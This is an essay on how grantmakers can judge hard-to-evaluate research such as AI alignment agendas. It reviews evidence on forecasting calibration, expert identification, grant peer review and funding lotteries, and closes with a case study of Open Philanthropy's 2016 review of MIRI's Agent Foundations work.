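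Choosing between grants requires telling likely successes from likely failures, and a well-calibrated forecaster may not be able to do that. If half of all projects succeed, a forecaster who gives every project a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated but no help in choosing between them. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), rewards this ability as well as calibration. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Open Philanthropy scored 0.217. Its staff were well calibrated but not much good at predicting which events would happen. Most of them had spent only seconds or minutes on each forecast.

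Even these figures may overstate the staff's accuracy, because the person who made a forecast usually also chose the question and scored the answer, and 487 forecasts were overdue for scoring. Many of the questions were also only indirectly related to the value of the research. For example, staff predicted whether a grantee would hire analysts, or whether they themselves would want to renew the grant. One staff member gave a 75% chance that an expert they trusted would think a grantee's work "very good" after two years, which could happen even if the expert was mistaken.

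Only 13% of the forecasts looked four or more years ahead. They were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but Prieto suspects that staff avoided distant questions that looked hard to predict. The charity evaluator GiveWell also had to wait for results, although it funds health programmes whose effects appear sooner. GiveWell's *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) covers 660 forecasts made between 2021 and 2023, of which 198 had results. GiveWell's researchers were slightly too optimistic about events they thought likely, and they and their grantees often underestimated how long things would take. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned forecasts on AI progress from Metaculus, an online forecasting platform. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) reports that 69 of the 111 questions had an answer by June 2023. Few claims in a research agenda are worded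 as precisely as those questions, which were written so that they could be answered.

An evaluator needs about 16 resolved yes-or-no predictions, on average, to favour by odds of 20 to 1 an expert who is right 80% of the time over someone tossing a coin. If an agenda yields one a year, that takes 16 years, which is too long for a funding decision. Researchers can speed this up by predicting intermediate results, such as whether a method will find a planted flaw within six months. A good score on these shows that they understand their experiments, but it is weaker evidence that the experiments bear on AI systems ten years later, which is often the claim in dispute. Coefficient Giving closed its fund for forecasting research in March 2026, but its grantmakers still forecast the results of their grants.

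### Does it take an expert to recognise one?

Track records and much else on Goldman's list depend on results that outsiders can see. In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, Nguyen calls a field a cognitive island if outsiders have no test of expertise in it and it has no link to another field that does have such a test. Aeronautical engineering is not an island, because anyone can see that planes rarely fall down. Particle physics is not one either, because although few people can judge a particle physicist, nuclear engineers depend on particle physics and everyone can see whether a reactor works. Nguyen thinks the likeliest islands are morality and aesthetics, and he adds that some fields are islands only to a degree. High-end finance before the mortgage crash may have been a partial island, since outsiders found it very hard to check.

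An evaluator can judge some alignment research by asking the people who use it. For example, engineers who use an interpretability tool to find faults in a working model can say whether it helped. Abstract theory about future systems has few such users, so there may be nobody to ask except other theorists.

Sometimes an evaluator can only judge experts by their own sense of the subject. If that sense is faulty, they will choose bad advisers, whose advice will then make their judgment worse. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber and stresses that it can happen without laziness or bad faith. A funder might hire the adviser whose views seem most sensible, let that adviser recommend further staff, and find after a few years that all the experts it trusts agree. People who disagree about the subject will also disagree about who its experts are, so they can't settle their dispute by appointing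 a panel.

Levy's objection covers ordinary science as well. He agrees that Goldman's criteria point to reliable experts, but argues that novices cannot apply them when they most need help. For example, a novice who wants to discount agreement among scientists because they are not independent has to know how much scientists in that field should rely on each other. All scientists rely on colleagues to some extent, and the right amount differs even between neighbouring specialties. Track records are also hard to judge. A driver can tell that the brake pads a mechanic fitted work, but not whether the old ones needed replacing. In long public disputes, each side has people with excellent credentials and accuses the other of groupthink and financial bias. Philosophers call it epistemic trespassing when an expert judges a question outside their own field, and they regard such judgements as unreliable.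 Levy argues that a novice who chooses between experts does much the same thing, with less training.

In his view, people use the criteria to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts the established universities will trust a professor at one of them, and someone who trusts a rival institution will follow its experts by the same reasoning. Checking credentials more carefully doesn't help if that initial trust is misplaced.

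Before Levy's paper, Grundmann had offered a more hopeful rule, that laypeople should accept members of the scientific community as experts in a minimal sense and follow their consensus. Science at its best selects people through training, open competition and criticism, and laypeople can know this without knowing any of the science. They should withdraw their trust if they learn that the selection has broken down, as it did in Soviet biology under Trofim Lysenko. The rule is sound for climate change, but it gives little guidance on the field of thirty, which has no long history of open competition and may have no consensus outside its founders' circle.

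Nguyen's own reply to the pessimists is more useful to a funder. Most people who seek advice know something about the subject, while the argument that nobody can find an expert on an island assumes a complete novice. He imagines an adviser who keeps raising arguments that he had not thought of but, on reflection, finds better than his own. This pattern gives him a reason to think the adviser knows more than he does. An evaluator can also test a researcher on a subject they both know and extend some trust to the rest of the researcher's work. For example, a programme officer who knows statistics but no alignment theory can check how carefully the researcher treats statistics.

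Levy's examples are also a selected group. He observes that if a track record were easy to read, people would have read it already and the dispute would be over. That is a good reason to expect little from the criteria in a dispute that has lasted for decades, often with one side paying to confuse the public. But with a new agenda, often nobody has yet asked who trained whom, who funds the work, or what the researchers predicted three years ago, and the answers may be plain. Levy is still right that the criteria help only an evaluator who already has some reliable source. He would put the effort into institutions that make trustworthy sources easier to recognise, and some of these already exist for policymakers.

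### Assessments that report disagreement

A policymaker can rely on a body set up to weigh experts. The main one for AI writes the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, with more than 100 contributing experts. Over 30 countries and several international organisations nominate people to a panel that comments on the drafts, but the writers decide what goes in. They summarise evidence and make no policy recommendations.

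Where experts disagree, the report describes the range of opinion instead of negotiating a single position. The 2025 edition recorded broad agreement that the AI systems of the time were not capable enough to pose a risk of people losing control of them. It also reported that some experts thought such a loss of control implausible within the next several years, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention.

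A lawmaker can learn from this in five minutes that neither side can claim the support of the whole field, which is valuable. But the lawmaker still won't know which group is right, and a funder will be even further from knowing which agenda to support. The 100 contributors also don't provide 100 independent opinions, since they read much of the same literature and comment on the same drafts. Problems that only a few researchers can explain, like those on Wei Dai's list, are also likely to get little space in a document that has to rest on published evidence.

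### The science court

Arthur Kantrowitz, an American physicist, wanted a body that would go further and give a verdict. In 1967 he proposed an institution for scientific judgement, soon known as the science court, to advise governments on the facts behind technical controversies. He wanted to separate the scientific part of a question from the political and moral part, to keep the advocates from also being the judges, and to publish the result. In 1976 a presidential task force he chaired worked out a procedure. Each side would appoint scientists as its advocates and list the factual claims in its case, and its opponents would accept or challenge each one. The advocates would then cross-examine each other on the disputed claims before a panel of judges, who would be able scientists from neighbouring fields with no stake in the matter. The judges would rule on these claims but make no policy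 recommendations.

A policymaker would have received a list of the claims both sides accepted, with rulings on the rest. The design also answers part of Levy's objection, because people who know how science works, rather than the novice, would judge how well each side argued.

No government ever held a full science court. The closest attempt was in 1977, when Governor Rudy Perpich of Minnesota proposed one to deal with a high-voltage power line that farmers were resisting. The farmers wanted the hearing to cover whether the region needed the line as well as its health effects, and the parties never agreed on terms. In the 1980s Kantrowitz and colleagues tried a smaller version at Dartmouth College, with opposing experts on the Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned American shield against nuclear missiles. It did not lead to a permanent institution.

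Critics had argued from the beginning that facts and values cannot be separated so neatly, and that whoever chooses the questions decides much of the outcome. Events in Minnesota supported their argument. The procedure also needed both sides to take part, and a side whose main objection is not about the facts has little to gain from a ruling on them.

A science court could assess some of the claims in an alignment agenda, such as whether a particular auditing method finds hidden goals in existing models. But whether a line of theory will matter for systems nobody has built is mostly a question of judgement, and advocates would struggle to turn it into a list of factual claims. Like the evaluator, judges from neighbouring fields would also lack some of the background needed to follow the argument.

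## Grant peer review and the reviewer's distance from the subject

Funders of science usually ask other scientists to read and score each proposal. The funder then needs only enough knowledge of the subject to choose the reviewers. The reviewers need far more, but a committee of ten or thirty people has to cover a whole field, so many of them judge proposals at some distance from their own research.

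### From proposal to decision

*Expert predictions and errors in research funding decisions* (Franzoni, Guerini and Stanaj, 2024) describes a fairly typical review process at the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a Danish foundation that mainly supports medical research. A programme officer checks that each application is eligible and passes it to a committee of 5 to 12 established scientists. At least two members, and about three on average, independently give it a single score and a short comment. The officer sets aside the applications with the worst scores, and the committee discusses one of these only if a member asks to rescue it. The committee then meets to discuss the rest and recommends which to fund, and the foundation's board follows the recommendation. The process takes about six months.

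Committees at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) are larger. Li (2013), in *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, describes how they handled the standard project grant at the time. A committee had 15 to 30 permanent members and 10 to 20 temporary ones, and reviewed 40 to 80 applications per meeting. Up to three members first scored each application on its significance, novelty, approach, investigator and research environment. A third to a half of applications went no further. For the others, the first readers presented their opinions, the committee discussed them, and everyone present voted. NIH then funded applications in order of average score until the money ran out.

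In a committee of 30, at least 27 votes came from members not assigned to review the application. They relied heavily on what their colleagues told them, so the applicant's argument had to remain convincing when someone else retold it.

A reviewer's distance from the subject limits which claims they can check. For example, a proposal may claim that its method is the best way to solve a problem. Franzoni and her co-authors point out that a reviewer who doesn't know the method has to take this on trust. A reviewer who knows the method but not the field can judge whether the method would work, but not whether other groups have a better one. Only a reviewer who knows both can raise considerations that the applicant left out.

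### Whose scores predicted results

To find out how much this matters, Franzoni and colleagues analysed 16,636 evaluations of 5,769 proposals submitted to the Novo Nordisk Foundation between 2012 and 2018. They used a language model to turn each proposal and each reviewer's earlier papers into vectors (lists of numbers that represent meaning), then scored how closely the vectors' directions matched, with 1 meaning identical. In their example, an endocrinologist scores 0.93 on a proposal about treating pre-diabetes, 0.78 on one about bowel cancer, and 0.41 on one about the activity of neurons. They counted the closest quarter of pairings, those above about 0.83, as reviews by domain experts.

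Franzoni and colleagues compared the scores with what the projects had produced by the end of 2023. Only funded projects have results, and they are a misleading sample. A proposal that won money despite a poor score probably had some other strength, so among funded projects even a good reviewer's low scores can look like mistakes. To correct for this, the researchers first modelled each proposal's chance of funding. The correction needs a variable that affects funding but not the research itself, and they chose the number of proposals the reviewer had to score that month, which ranged from 1 to 189. This choice is questionable because workload depends mainly on how many people apply, and a popular call may attract different research. But experts' scores also predicted results better in ordinary regressions without the correction.

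Across all reviewers, scores barely predicted a project's results, but they predicted more when the reviewer was closer to the subject. The table shows how much lower a project's results were, on average, when a reviewer ranked it one fifth further down the ranking.

| Result | Reviewer of average closeness (0.74) | Closer reviewer (0.86) |
|---|---|---|
| Publications | 11% lower | 21% lower |
| Citations | 31% lower | 52% lower |
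| Citations relative to the field's average | 21% lower | 38% lower |
| Attention outside academia | 20% lower | 33% lower |

When Franzoni and colleagues instead split the reviewers into two groups, a score one-fifth worse from a domain expert was associated with 63% fewer citations, while other reviewers' scores had no detectable relation to results. This is the paper's main finding, but the table suggests that predictive ability declines gradually and that reviewers of average closeness still have some. On the same trend, reviewers at about 0.62 would have almost no ability to predict publications.

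Reviewers' prominence did not make up for their distance from the subject. Those who had published in *Science* or *Nature* had somewhat more influence on what the foundation funded, but their scores were no better at predicting results. By contrast, Makany and Zinovyeva (2026), in *Top Researchers on Scientific Committees*, studied Italy's national system for qualifying academics, which assigns evaluators to committees at random, and found that committees with better-published members chose candidates who later did better. But those committees judged people by their records, and a distinguished scientist may recognise a good record without being able to follow a proposal in another specialty.

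Domain experts also made larger errors than other reviewers on average, even though their predictions were better. Both can be true because a reviewer can rank projects in the right order while rating them all too generously. Suppose three projects end up in the third, fourth and fifth (lowest) quintiles. An expert who placed them in the first, second and third would have the order right but be two quintiles too generous each time. A distant reviewer who placed all three in the fourth would be off by less than one quintile on average, but wouldn't help the funder choose between them.

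Experts were more accurate than other reviewers when they gave poor scores, but less accurate when they gave the top score. Franzoni and colleagues found no sign that this was because experts were betting on novel projects. They suggest that experts may overestimate the importance of their own field, favour proposals that fit what they already believe, or push projects in their area for strategic reasons. Adding more experts would not cancel an error they share. An evaluator who consults a close colleague of the applicant should therefore give more weight to the colleague's objections than to their praise. However, the evidence for trusting the objections is limited, because researchers can check a poor score only when the committee funded the project anyway.

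The study covers one funder and 72 reviewers, and programme officers chose who read what. If they gave experts the more conventional proposals, whose results are easier to predict, the experts would look better than they are. *Causal Impact of Content-Aligned Expertise on Grant Peer-Review Predictive Performance* (Franzoni, 2025) describes a trial that avoids this problem. Biomedical scientists whose expertise is close to some proposals and further from others are randomly assigned to one kind or the other and asked to predict the project's results. The plan called for at least 490 reviews between December 2025 and January 2026. *Causal impact of content expertise on predictions of biomedical research outcomes* (Franzoni and Stanaj, 2026) gives a later expected end date of mid-March. No results appear to be public yet.

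### Closer reviewers, lower scores

An earlier experiment did assign reviewers at random, but it measured only their scores. For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) ran the first round of review in a grant competition on endocrine disease at an American medical school. They recruited 142 of the school's researchers, some of whom had never published on the subject, and gave each 15 of the 150 proposals, for a total of 2,130 reviewer-proposal pairs. The proposals averaged six pages and were anonymous, and reviewers didn't know who the other reviewers were. They rated each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10.

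The researchers measured distance by comparing the standard subject keywords of each proposal with those of the reviewer's publications. Each proposal had about 14 reviewers and each reviewer had 15 proposals, so they could adjust for differences in proposal quality and reviewer harshness. The closest reviewers scored a proposal 0.86 points lower than the most distant ones, which is about half the typical spread of scores that remained after these adjustments.

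Boudreau and his co-authors think that reviewers closer to the subject notice more, and that most of the extra things they notice are faults. Anyone in medicine can see a proposal's promise, but only a specialist can see that its assay won't work. If this is right, a funder can't compare scores from reviewers at different distances. A proposal that happens to get three close reviewers starts almost a point behind one that gets three distant ones.

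The researchers didn't follow up the proposals, so the experiment can't show that the harsher reviewers were right. They calculated that ranking proposals only by the reviewer closest to the subject would move each one by 32 places on average. A random ranking would move them by about 50. Much of the 32-place shift would come from relying on one reviewer instead of fourteen.

Reviewers also marked down the most novel proposals. The researchers counted a proposal as novel if many of its pairs of keywords had never appeared together in the medical literature. Scores rose with a little novelty but fell steeply at the highest levels. This result is less certain than the one about distance, because nobody can assign novelty to a proposal at random. It also depends on statistical controls for topic, author and presentation. Without them, the penalty shrank from 2.67 points to 0.25, which could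 be due to chance. It is also possible that the most novel ideas really were worse. Still, the penalty is what one would expect if reviewers interpret an unfamiliar idea through the ideas they already have, as the imagined engineer did with Christiano's anomaly detection.

### Better informed and biased

At NIH, applicants benefited from having reviewers whose work was close to theirs. The economist Danielle Li linked almost 100,000 applications to the committees that judged them, and counted a reviewer as related to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Good scientists get more citations, so simply comparing applicants by their number of related reviewers would have confused favouritism with quality. Li therefore compared applicants who had the same number of related reviewers at the same meeting but different numbers of permanent members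 among those reviewers, because permanent members have more influence.

Li could also measure the quality of rejected applications. Applicants for large NIH grants have often nearly finished the research, and publish it even if NIH turns them down. She matched applications to papers that came out too soon for the grant to have affected them, and counted the papers' citations.

In the 2013 draft of the study, each additional permanent committee member working in an applicant's area raised the applicant's chance of funding by 3.1%, as much as a considerable improvement in quality would have. But committees were also better at telling strong applications from weak ones when a permanent member worked in the area. In the published version, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, Li (2017) concludes that this knowledge helps decisions slightly more than the bias harms them. Excluding closely linked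 reviewers would lower the average quality of funded projects by around 3%, according to the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017).

Boudreau and colleagues found that closeness lowers scores, while Li found that it raises the chance of funding. Both could be right, because they measured different things. The medical school's reviewers did not know whose proposal they were reading. NIH reviewers did, and a reviewer who has cited an applicant usually thinks well of that person's work. The medical school also recorded each reviewer's private score, whereas Li could observe only the NIH committee's decision, made after a related member had a chance to argue for the applicant. NIH reviewers also had more at stake, since NIH grants sustain whole specialties, while the first round of the school's competition offered twelve prizes of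 $2,500 and a better chance at later seed money.

Franzoni and colleagues' study of a Danish foundation, like the medical school study, measured closeness by subject matter and used scores that reviewers gave before any discussion. But the foundation's reviewers knew who was applying and were awarding large grants, and the closer reviewers gave higher scores, as at NIH. This suggests that the applicants' identities and the size of the grants matter more than committee discussion, though officers had not assigned the proposals at random. Reviewers close to the subject probably see more faults and also have more reason to overlook them.

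Hiding names would achieve little in a small field like the earlier example of thirty alignment researchers, because everyone would recognise the author from the argument. A funder who wants an informed review of an unusual agenda, as Open Philanthropy did when it assessed MIRI, has to accept reviewers with some bias or some ignorance of the subject. Li's estimate supports accepting the bias, but it comes from biomedicine, where even a committee's distant members share most of the applicant's background and nobody doubts that disease is a problem.

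### How finely panels can rank

Even well-informed panels cannot reliably rank good proposals. In 2015 Danielle Li and Leila Agha reported in *Science* that NIH grants with better scores produced more papers, citations and patents. Ferric Fang and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that grants with better scores were somewhat more productive, but Lab Manager quotes the researchers as calling the differences "extremely small". Franzoni and colleagues interpret the two papers together as showing that scores predict results at the very top of the ranking but only weakly near the cut-off, where most of the hard decisions are.

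*Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) reviews other tests, whose results were no better for peer review. One used 6,873 grants from the NIH institute for heart and lung research to test whether rankings could distinguish grants that produced a top-tenth paper from those that did not. Given one of each, the ranking put the more successful grant first 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In Australia, researchers simulated drawing different reviewers for 2,705 applications. Of the 620 that had been funded, 59% would sometimes have been rejected, and only 9% of all applications were funded under every draw.

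Elizabeth Pier and colleagues (2018) had 43 reviewers assess 25 NIH applications in a reconstruction of the agency's process. Reviewers of the same application agreed no more than reviewers of different ones. All 25 had eventually won funding, so the sample contained no bad applications. The result is therefore a fair test of how well peer review chooses between good proposals, but not of peer review as a whole. *Field Experiments in the Science of Science* (Boudreau 2026), a survey of experiments on peer review by the first author of the medical school study, comes to a similar view. The evidence is consistent with peer review being more reliable at filtering out weak work than at ranking strong work.

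Studies of forecasting raise a more basic doubt about whether specialists predict better at all. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, examined 53,298 forecasts of social science results collected on a prediction platform. The average forecast was quite informative, and academics did slightly better than other people, but expertise in the study's field did not improve accuracy. More confident forecasters were less accurate. DellaVigna and Pope (2018), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, had already found that neither academic rank nor field made forecasts more accurate. However, Grossmann, Rotella and colleagues (2023), in *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists’ forecasts of societal change*, found that social scientists predicted better in areas where they had expertise.

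The tasks differ in how much a forecaster needs to know to understand the question. Anyone can read a description of an experiment that pays people to exercise and guess how many will go to the gym, but most readers would need some training to follow a proposal on gut bacteria and metabolism. This may explain why closeness to the subject mattered for the Danish grants. An abstract alignment agenda is more like the gut bacteria proposal. But whether such an agenda will eventually matter depends on what AI companies and governments do, and specialists may have no advantage in predicting that.

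### Citations and prevented harm

Nearly all of this evidence measures success by publications and citations. These are a reasonable if crude measure for research meant to be useful to other researchers. They can entirely fail to capture the success of an agenda meant to prevent a harm, because success then means that the harm doesn't happen.

Suppose a research agenda, if it succeeds, would lower the chance of a serious AI accident over ten years from 10% to 8%, which would be a large benefit. Ten years pass without an accident. That was 92% likely if the research worked and 90% likely if it didn't, so by Bayes' rule the odds that it worked rise by a factor of only 1.02. Nobody can judge reviewers by an outcome like this, so funders rely on things they can count instead.

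Citation counts can also mislead. Many people will use and cite a method that makes AI systems more capable, including those who make the danger worse, while a proof that a popular safety method cannot work may save years of effort and attract few citations. A field of thirty people produces few citations of any kind. One of the measures used by Franzoni and colleagues corrects for this by comparing papers with the average for their field, but that comparison can't show whether the field was worth funding. A paper's citations also count the same whether it appears before or after the decision it was meant to influence.

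This affects how far the finding about domain experts generalizes. Close reviewers belong to the community that will later cite the work, so they may partly be predicting their colleagues' taste. Their scores also predicted attention outside academia, which suggests that they know more than what their colleagues like. But whether anyone needs the result is a separate question, and experts' enthusiasm for their own field is most likely to mislead there.

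### Lotteries and golden tickets

If panels can recognise bad proposals but cannot rank good ones, a funder can use a partial lottery. Reviewers reject the weak proposals and sometimes accept a few outstanding ones, and the funder draws lots among the rest. If 30 proposals remain and there is money for 15, each has an even chance.

Some evidence suggests that little is lost by funding projects that fall just below the cut-off. With extra money from the 2009 US stimulus package, the NIH heart and lung institute funded 165 projects that had missed the cut-off as well as 458 that had made it. Wang reports that the two groups did not clearly differ in citation impact per dollar. But a lottery among everything that reviewers reject would be wasteful. Wang asked which of 10,625 papers rejected by a leading machine learning conference a funder-like body should have rescued, and found that those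 with the highest average scores went on to gain more citations than a random draw would have.

The Health Research Council of New Zealand awards some grants by ballot after a quality check, and applicants favoured the method by about two to one. The Scientist's *Q&A* reports that the Novo Nordisk Foundation, hoping to reduce bias, began a three-year trial of the method covering about a tenth of its project funding. Applicants' approval doesn't show whether the research was any better. A lottery also doesn't help an agenda whose argument the reviewers couldn't follow, since that agenda will probably fail the quality check and never enter the draw.

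Such an agenda might benefit from a golden ticket, which lets one reviewer get a proposal funded even if the rest of the panel would reject it. This seems well suited to cases in which only one panel member has the background to understand the argument. The Danish foundation Villum Fonden has given its reviewers this power in one programme since 2017, and the US National Science Foundation has proposed trials.

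Wang's data are discouraging. If the conference had accepted a tenth more papers, choosing those with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer would have worked about as well as choosing at random. Papers chosen by average score ranked 7.75 percentile points higher in later citations. The data cover conference papers rather than grants, and Wang could not tell whether the enthusiastic reviewer was also the one closest to the subject. A ticket reserved for the closest reviewer might do better, but it would rely on strong praise from a domain expert, the kind of judgement that Franzoni and colleagues found least accurate.

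### Applicants as reviewers

Funders could also look for reviewers who are closer to the subject. Franzoni and colleagues recommend bringing in outside specialists when a proposal falls beyond the panel's expertise. These specialists are busy and hard to find, which is one reason for the interest in AI models as grant reviewers. Another option is distributed peer review, in which every applicant must review some of the other applications. This guarantees enough reviewers, and most of them will know the subject of the call. Observatories already allocate telescope time this way. The Volkswagen Foundation, a large German research funder, presented its own test in April 2025 as part of the Research on Research Institute's *AFIRE Funders’ Forum Event series (2024-2025)*.

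The obvious weakness of distributed review is that the reviewers are competitors, which matters more in small competitions than in large ones. If 100 equally good applicants compete for 20 grants, each has a 20% chance, and getting one rival rejected raises it to 20.2%. With 10 applicants and 2 grants, getting one rival rejected raises it to 22.2%, a gain about ten times as large. The risk is therefore greatest in a small field, where reviewers close to the subject are hardest to find. Applicants who all belong to that field are also unlikely to question whether its central problem is real.

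### Probabilities and payoffs instead of a score

A single score hides why a reviewer dislikes a proposal. A 4 out of 10 may mean that the project will probably fail, or that it would achieve little even if it succeeded. Some researchers on science funding have therefore proposed asking for the two judgements separately and combining them:

expected value = probability of success × value if it succeeds.

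A safe project with a 90% chance of producing something worth 10 units has an expected value of 9, while a risky one with a 5% chance of producing something worth 400 has an expected value of 20. The risky project should therefore win, although a panel that averages its impressions might well prefer the safe one. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation, has worked with the forecasting platform Metaculus to pilot this expected-value approach on research proposals. A pilot can show whether reviewers can produce such estimates, but we can't tell whether the estimates help them select better research until that research is done.

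Using two numbers helps an evaluator without the background mainly because different people can supply them. Reviewers close to the subject can estimate how likely the method is to work, which is what they know best. The funder can estimate what success would be worth, perhaps with help from people who know how AI companies make decisions. This keeps the specialists' high opinion of their own field out of the second estimate. Two reviewers who disagree can also find out whether they disagree about the method or about its importance.

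Estimates of a project's chance of success are least reliable for risky projects, where they matter most. In the example, the risky project falls behind the safe one if its chance of success is below 2.25%, and few people can tell a 2% chance from a 5% chance by reading a proposal. Checking the estimates against outcomes is also slow, because even among 100 such projects, about five would succeed if the chance was 5% and about two if it was 2%.

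## One agenda under outside review: Open Philanthropy and MIRI, 2016 to 2019

In 2016 Open Philanthropy had to decide how much money to give MIRI, which worked outside academia on problems that often didn't fit any academic subfield. Open Philanthropy found the research "especially difficult to evaluate" because few people had the background to judge it. It organised an unusually thorough review, then published its reasoning and most of the reviews.

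### What MIRI was working on

In its main research agenda, Agent Foundations, MIRI looked for the principles by which an ideal AI system would reason and make decisions. It set aside the question of whether a real computer could follow them in a reasonable time.

Much of the work concerned logical uncertainty. Suppose someone asks how likely it is that a very distant digit of pi is 7. The digit is already determined, so standard probability theory allows only the answers 0 and 1, but a person without time to compute it should say one in ten. MIRI wanted general rules for making such guesses in a way that is consistent with logic. For example, the probabilities of the ten possible digits should never add up to more than 1.

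MIRI also studied programs that reason about themselves. One example is software that installs a new version of itself only after proving that the new version is safe. The new version must be able to check its own successor in the same way. Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent logical system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so the program can't trust every proof that its successor would accept. One MIRI paper described a way around this problem, in which the program starts with assumptions strong enough for a fixed number of upgrades and uses up one level of them at each upgrade.

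Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, explained that formal logic was the best tool available for studying a reasoner that cannot work out everything that follows from what it knows. MIRI did not expect advanced AI to run on formal logic. Soares (2016) wrote in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* that probability theory helps people understand algorithms that learn from data, and that he expected a theory of logical uncertainty to help in a similar way with systems that reason abstractly. He thought it would be very hard to make a smarter-than-human system safe without that understanding.

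### Who reviewed the work, and what they had to answer

MIRI submitted five results from the previous 18 months, four on logical uncertainty and one on self-reference. Open Philanthropy had asked for work by newer staff, to see what an additional hire might contribute. Its four technical advisers were Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, and two of them read each of the four written results. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student were the outside reviewers, but Open Philanthropy found only one reviewer with the right background for the paper on self-reference. MIRI presented the fifth result, logical induction, in confidence to Christiano and to Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risk.

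The outside reviewers and the advisers answered different questions. Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, asked the reviewers whether the arguments were reasonable, how novel and difficult the results were, and how much they improved the understanding of reasoning with limited computation. He left AI risk out of their questions, so they could judge the mathematics without having an opinion on whether AI is dangerous. The advisers had to say how far the results advanced MIRI's agenda, whatever they thought of that agenda, and then to what extent further work of this kind would reduce the risk from AI.

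The advisers were among the few people who knew both machine learning and the arguments about AI risk, but they were not neutral. MIRI (2016) noted that all four had recently co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which proposed different problems to work on.

Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda, mostly how it related to safety. That is about four times the 24 hours in the earlier example of an evaluator who is 12 steps short. Even so, Open Philanthropy wasn't confident that it fully understood the research. Midway through, Dewey wrote down what he had understood, and the draft revealed many misunderstandings that neither he nor Soares had noticed in conversation. They would have saved time if Dewey had explained the argument back to Soares at the start.

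### What the reviewers concluded

The paper on self-reference got the best reception. Its outside reviewer, in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), calls it an important milestone and estimates that about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately. One of the advisers thought it the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but felt "really unexcited about this as safety research", because they expected AI systems to rely on rules of thumb rather than proofs. A single score would have hidden the difference between the adviser's opinion of the work's quality and their opinion of its value for safety.

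The other published reviews were less enthusiastic. One paper dealt with predicting the results of computations that take longer and longer to finish. One outside reviewer found gaps in its proofs and thought an expert could reproduce the results in a couple of weeks, then take another month or two to write them up correctly. The other thought a competent graduate student would need a day or two. Both specialists considered the paper minor, but their estimates of its difficulty differed widely.

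Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and a colleague posted clarifications. The first reviewer had asked why the paper didn't use a standard forecasting method, and Soares replied that it contained an example constructed to show that method failing. A funder who couldn't follow the mathematics could still have asked the reviewer whether this reply answered the question.

The advisers often had to guess why MIRI cared about a result. One wrote that they were not entirely sure which obstacles to safe AI MIRI had in mind, then offered several possibilities. Another listed ways a paper on logical uncertainty might prove relevant after all. The first was that the adviser had misjudged the paper, which the adviser thought very possible.

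Open Philanthropy concluded from the full review that MIRI had made relatively limited progress, comparable to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. It also concluded, more tentatively, that the agenda had little potential to reduce AI risk compared with other research it might fund. The advisers agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution, arrived within 20 years through deep learning. Deep learning trains large neural networks on data, without providing a clear theory of how the resulting systems reason.

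### Predicting the reviews in advance

Before the papers went to the outside reviewers, Beckstead asked Soares to predict the reviews and to say which results the funder should treat as informative. Soares gave probabilities for a bad, middling or good reception.

| Paper | Bad | Middling | Good | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inductive coherence (logical uncertainty) | 20% | 60% | 20% | Neither reviewer was much impressed |
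| Delayed computations (logical uncertainty) | 35% | 57% | 8% | Both reviewers thought it minor, and one found gaps in the proofs |
| Optimal predictors (logical uncertainty) | 40% | 35% | 25% | Very mixed reviews |
| Self-reference | 25% | 65% | 10% | A favourable review |

He was roughly right about the general tone but wrong about the paper on self-reference, which he had given a 10% chance of a good reception. He had also said he would be surprised if anyone called the result on delayed computations incorrect. He had warned that he hadn't thought hard about the numbers.

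Soares also explained why he expected so little enthusiasm. He thought the papers on inductive coherence and delayed computations mattered mainly in combination, because each captured a feature of good reasoning and the obvious ways of achieving the two features were incompatible. Attempts to reconcile them had led to logical induction, which the outside reviewers did not see. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued more generally that methods useful for real AI systems would probably have very simple cores, and that a reviewer who hadn't struggled with the problem would think they could have found those cores themselves. If so, how hard a result was to derive is a poor test of its value.

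According to Open Philanthropy, MIRI had predicted that reviewers with so little time would probably be unimpressed whether or not the research had made substantial progress. An accurate prediction does not show that the work is good, since someone who wrote worthless papers could also predict poor reviews. If valuable work had a 60% chance of a lukewarm review and worthless work a 70% chance, then by Bayes' rule a lukewarm review would lower a 10% probability that the work is valuable only to about 9%. Soares gave a single set of numbers covering both valuable and worthless work. If reviewers would respond to the two so similarly, a funder should find that out before commissioning reviews, because the reviews will hardly affect the decision.

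### Why MIRI got $500,000

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year. It had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. It thought one could make a case for any amount from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and chose $500,000 to signal its attitude.

Open Philanthropy reached a mostly negative verdict on the argument but didn't fully trust its own judgment. Christiano had thought about these questions for longer than the other advisers and tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI, possibly because he understood the problem better. If he was right, the research could be very valuable, and few other funders would pay for it.

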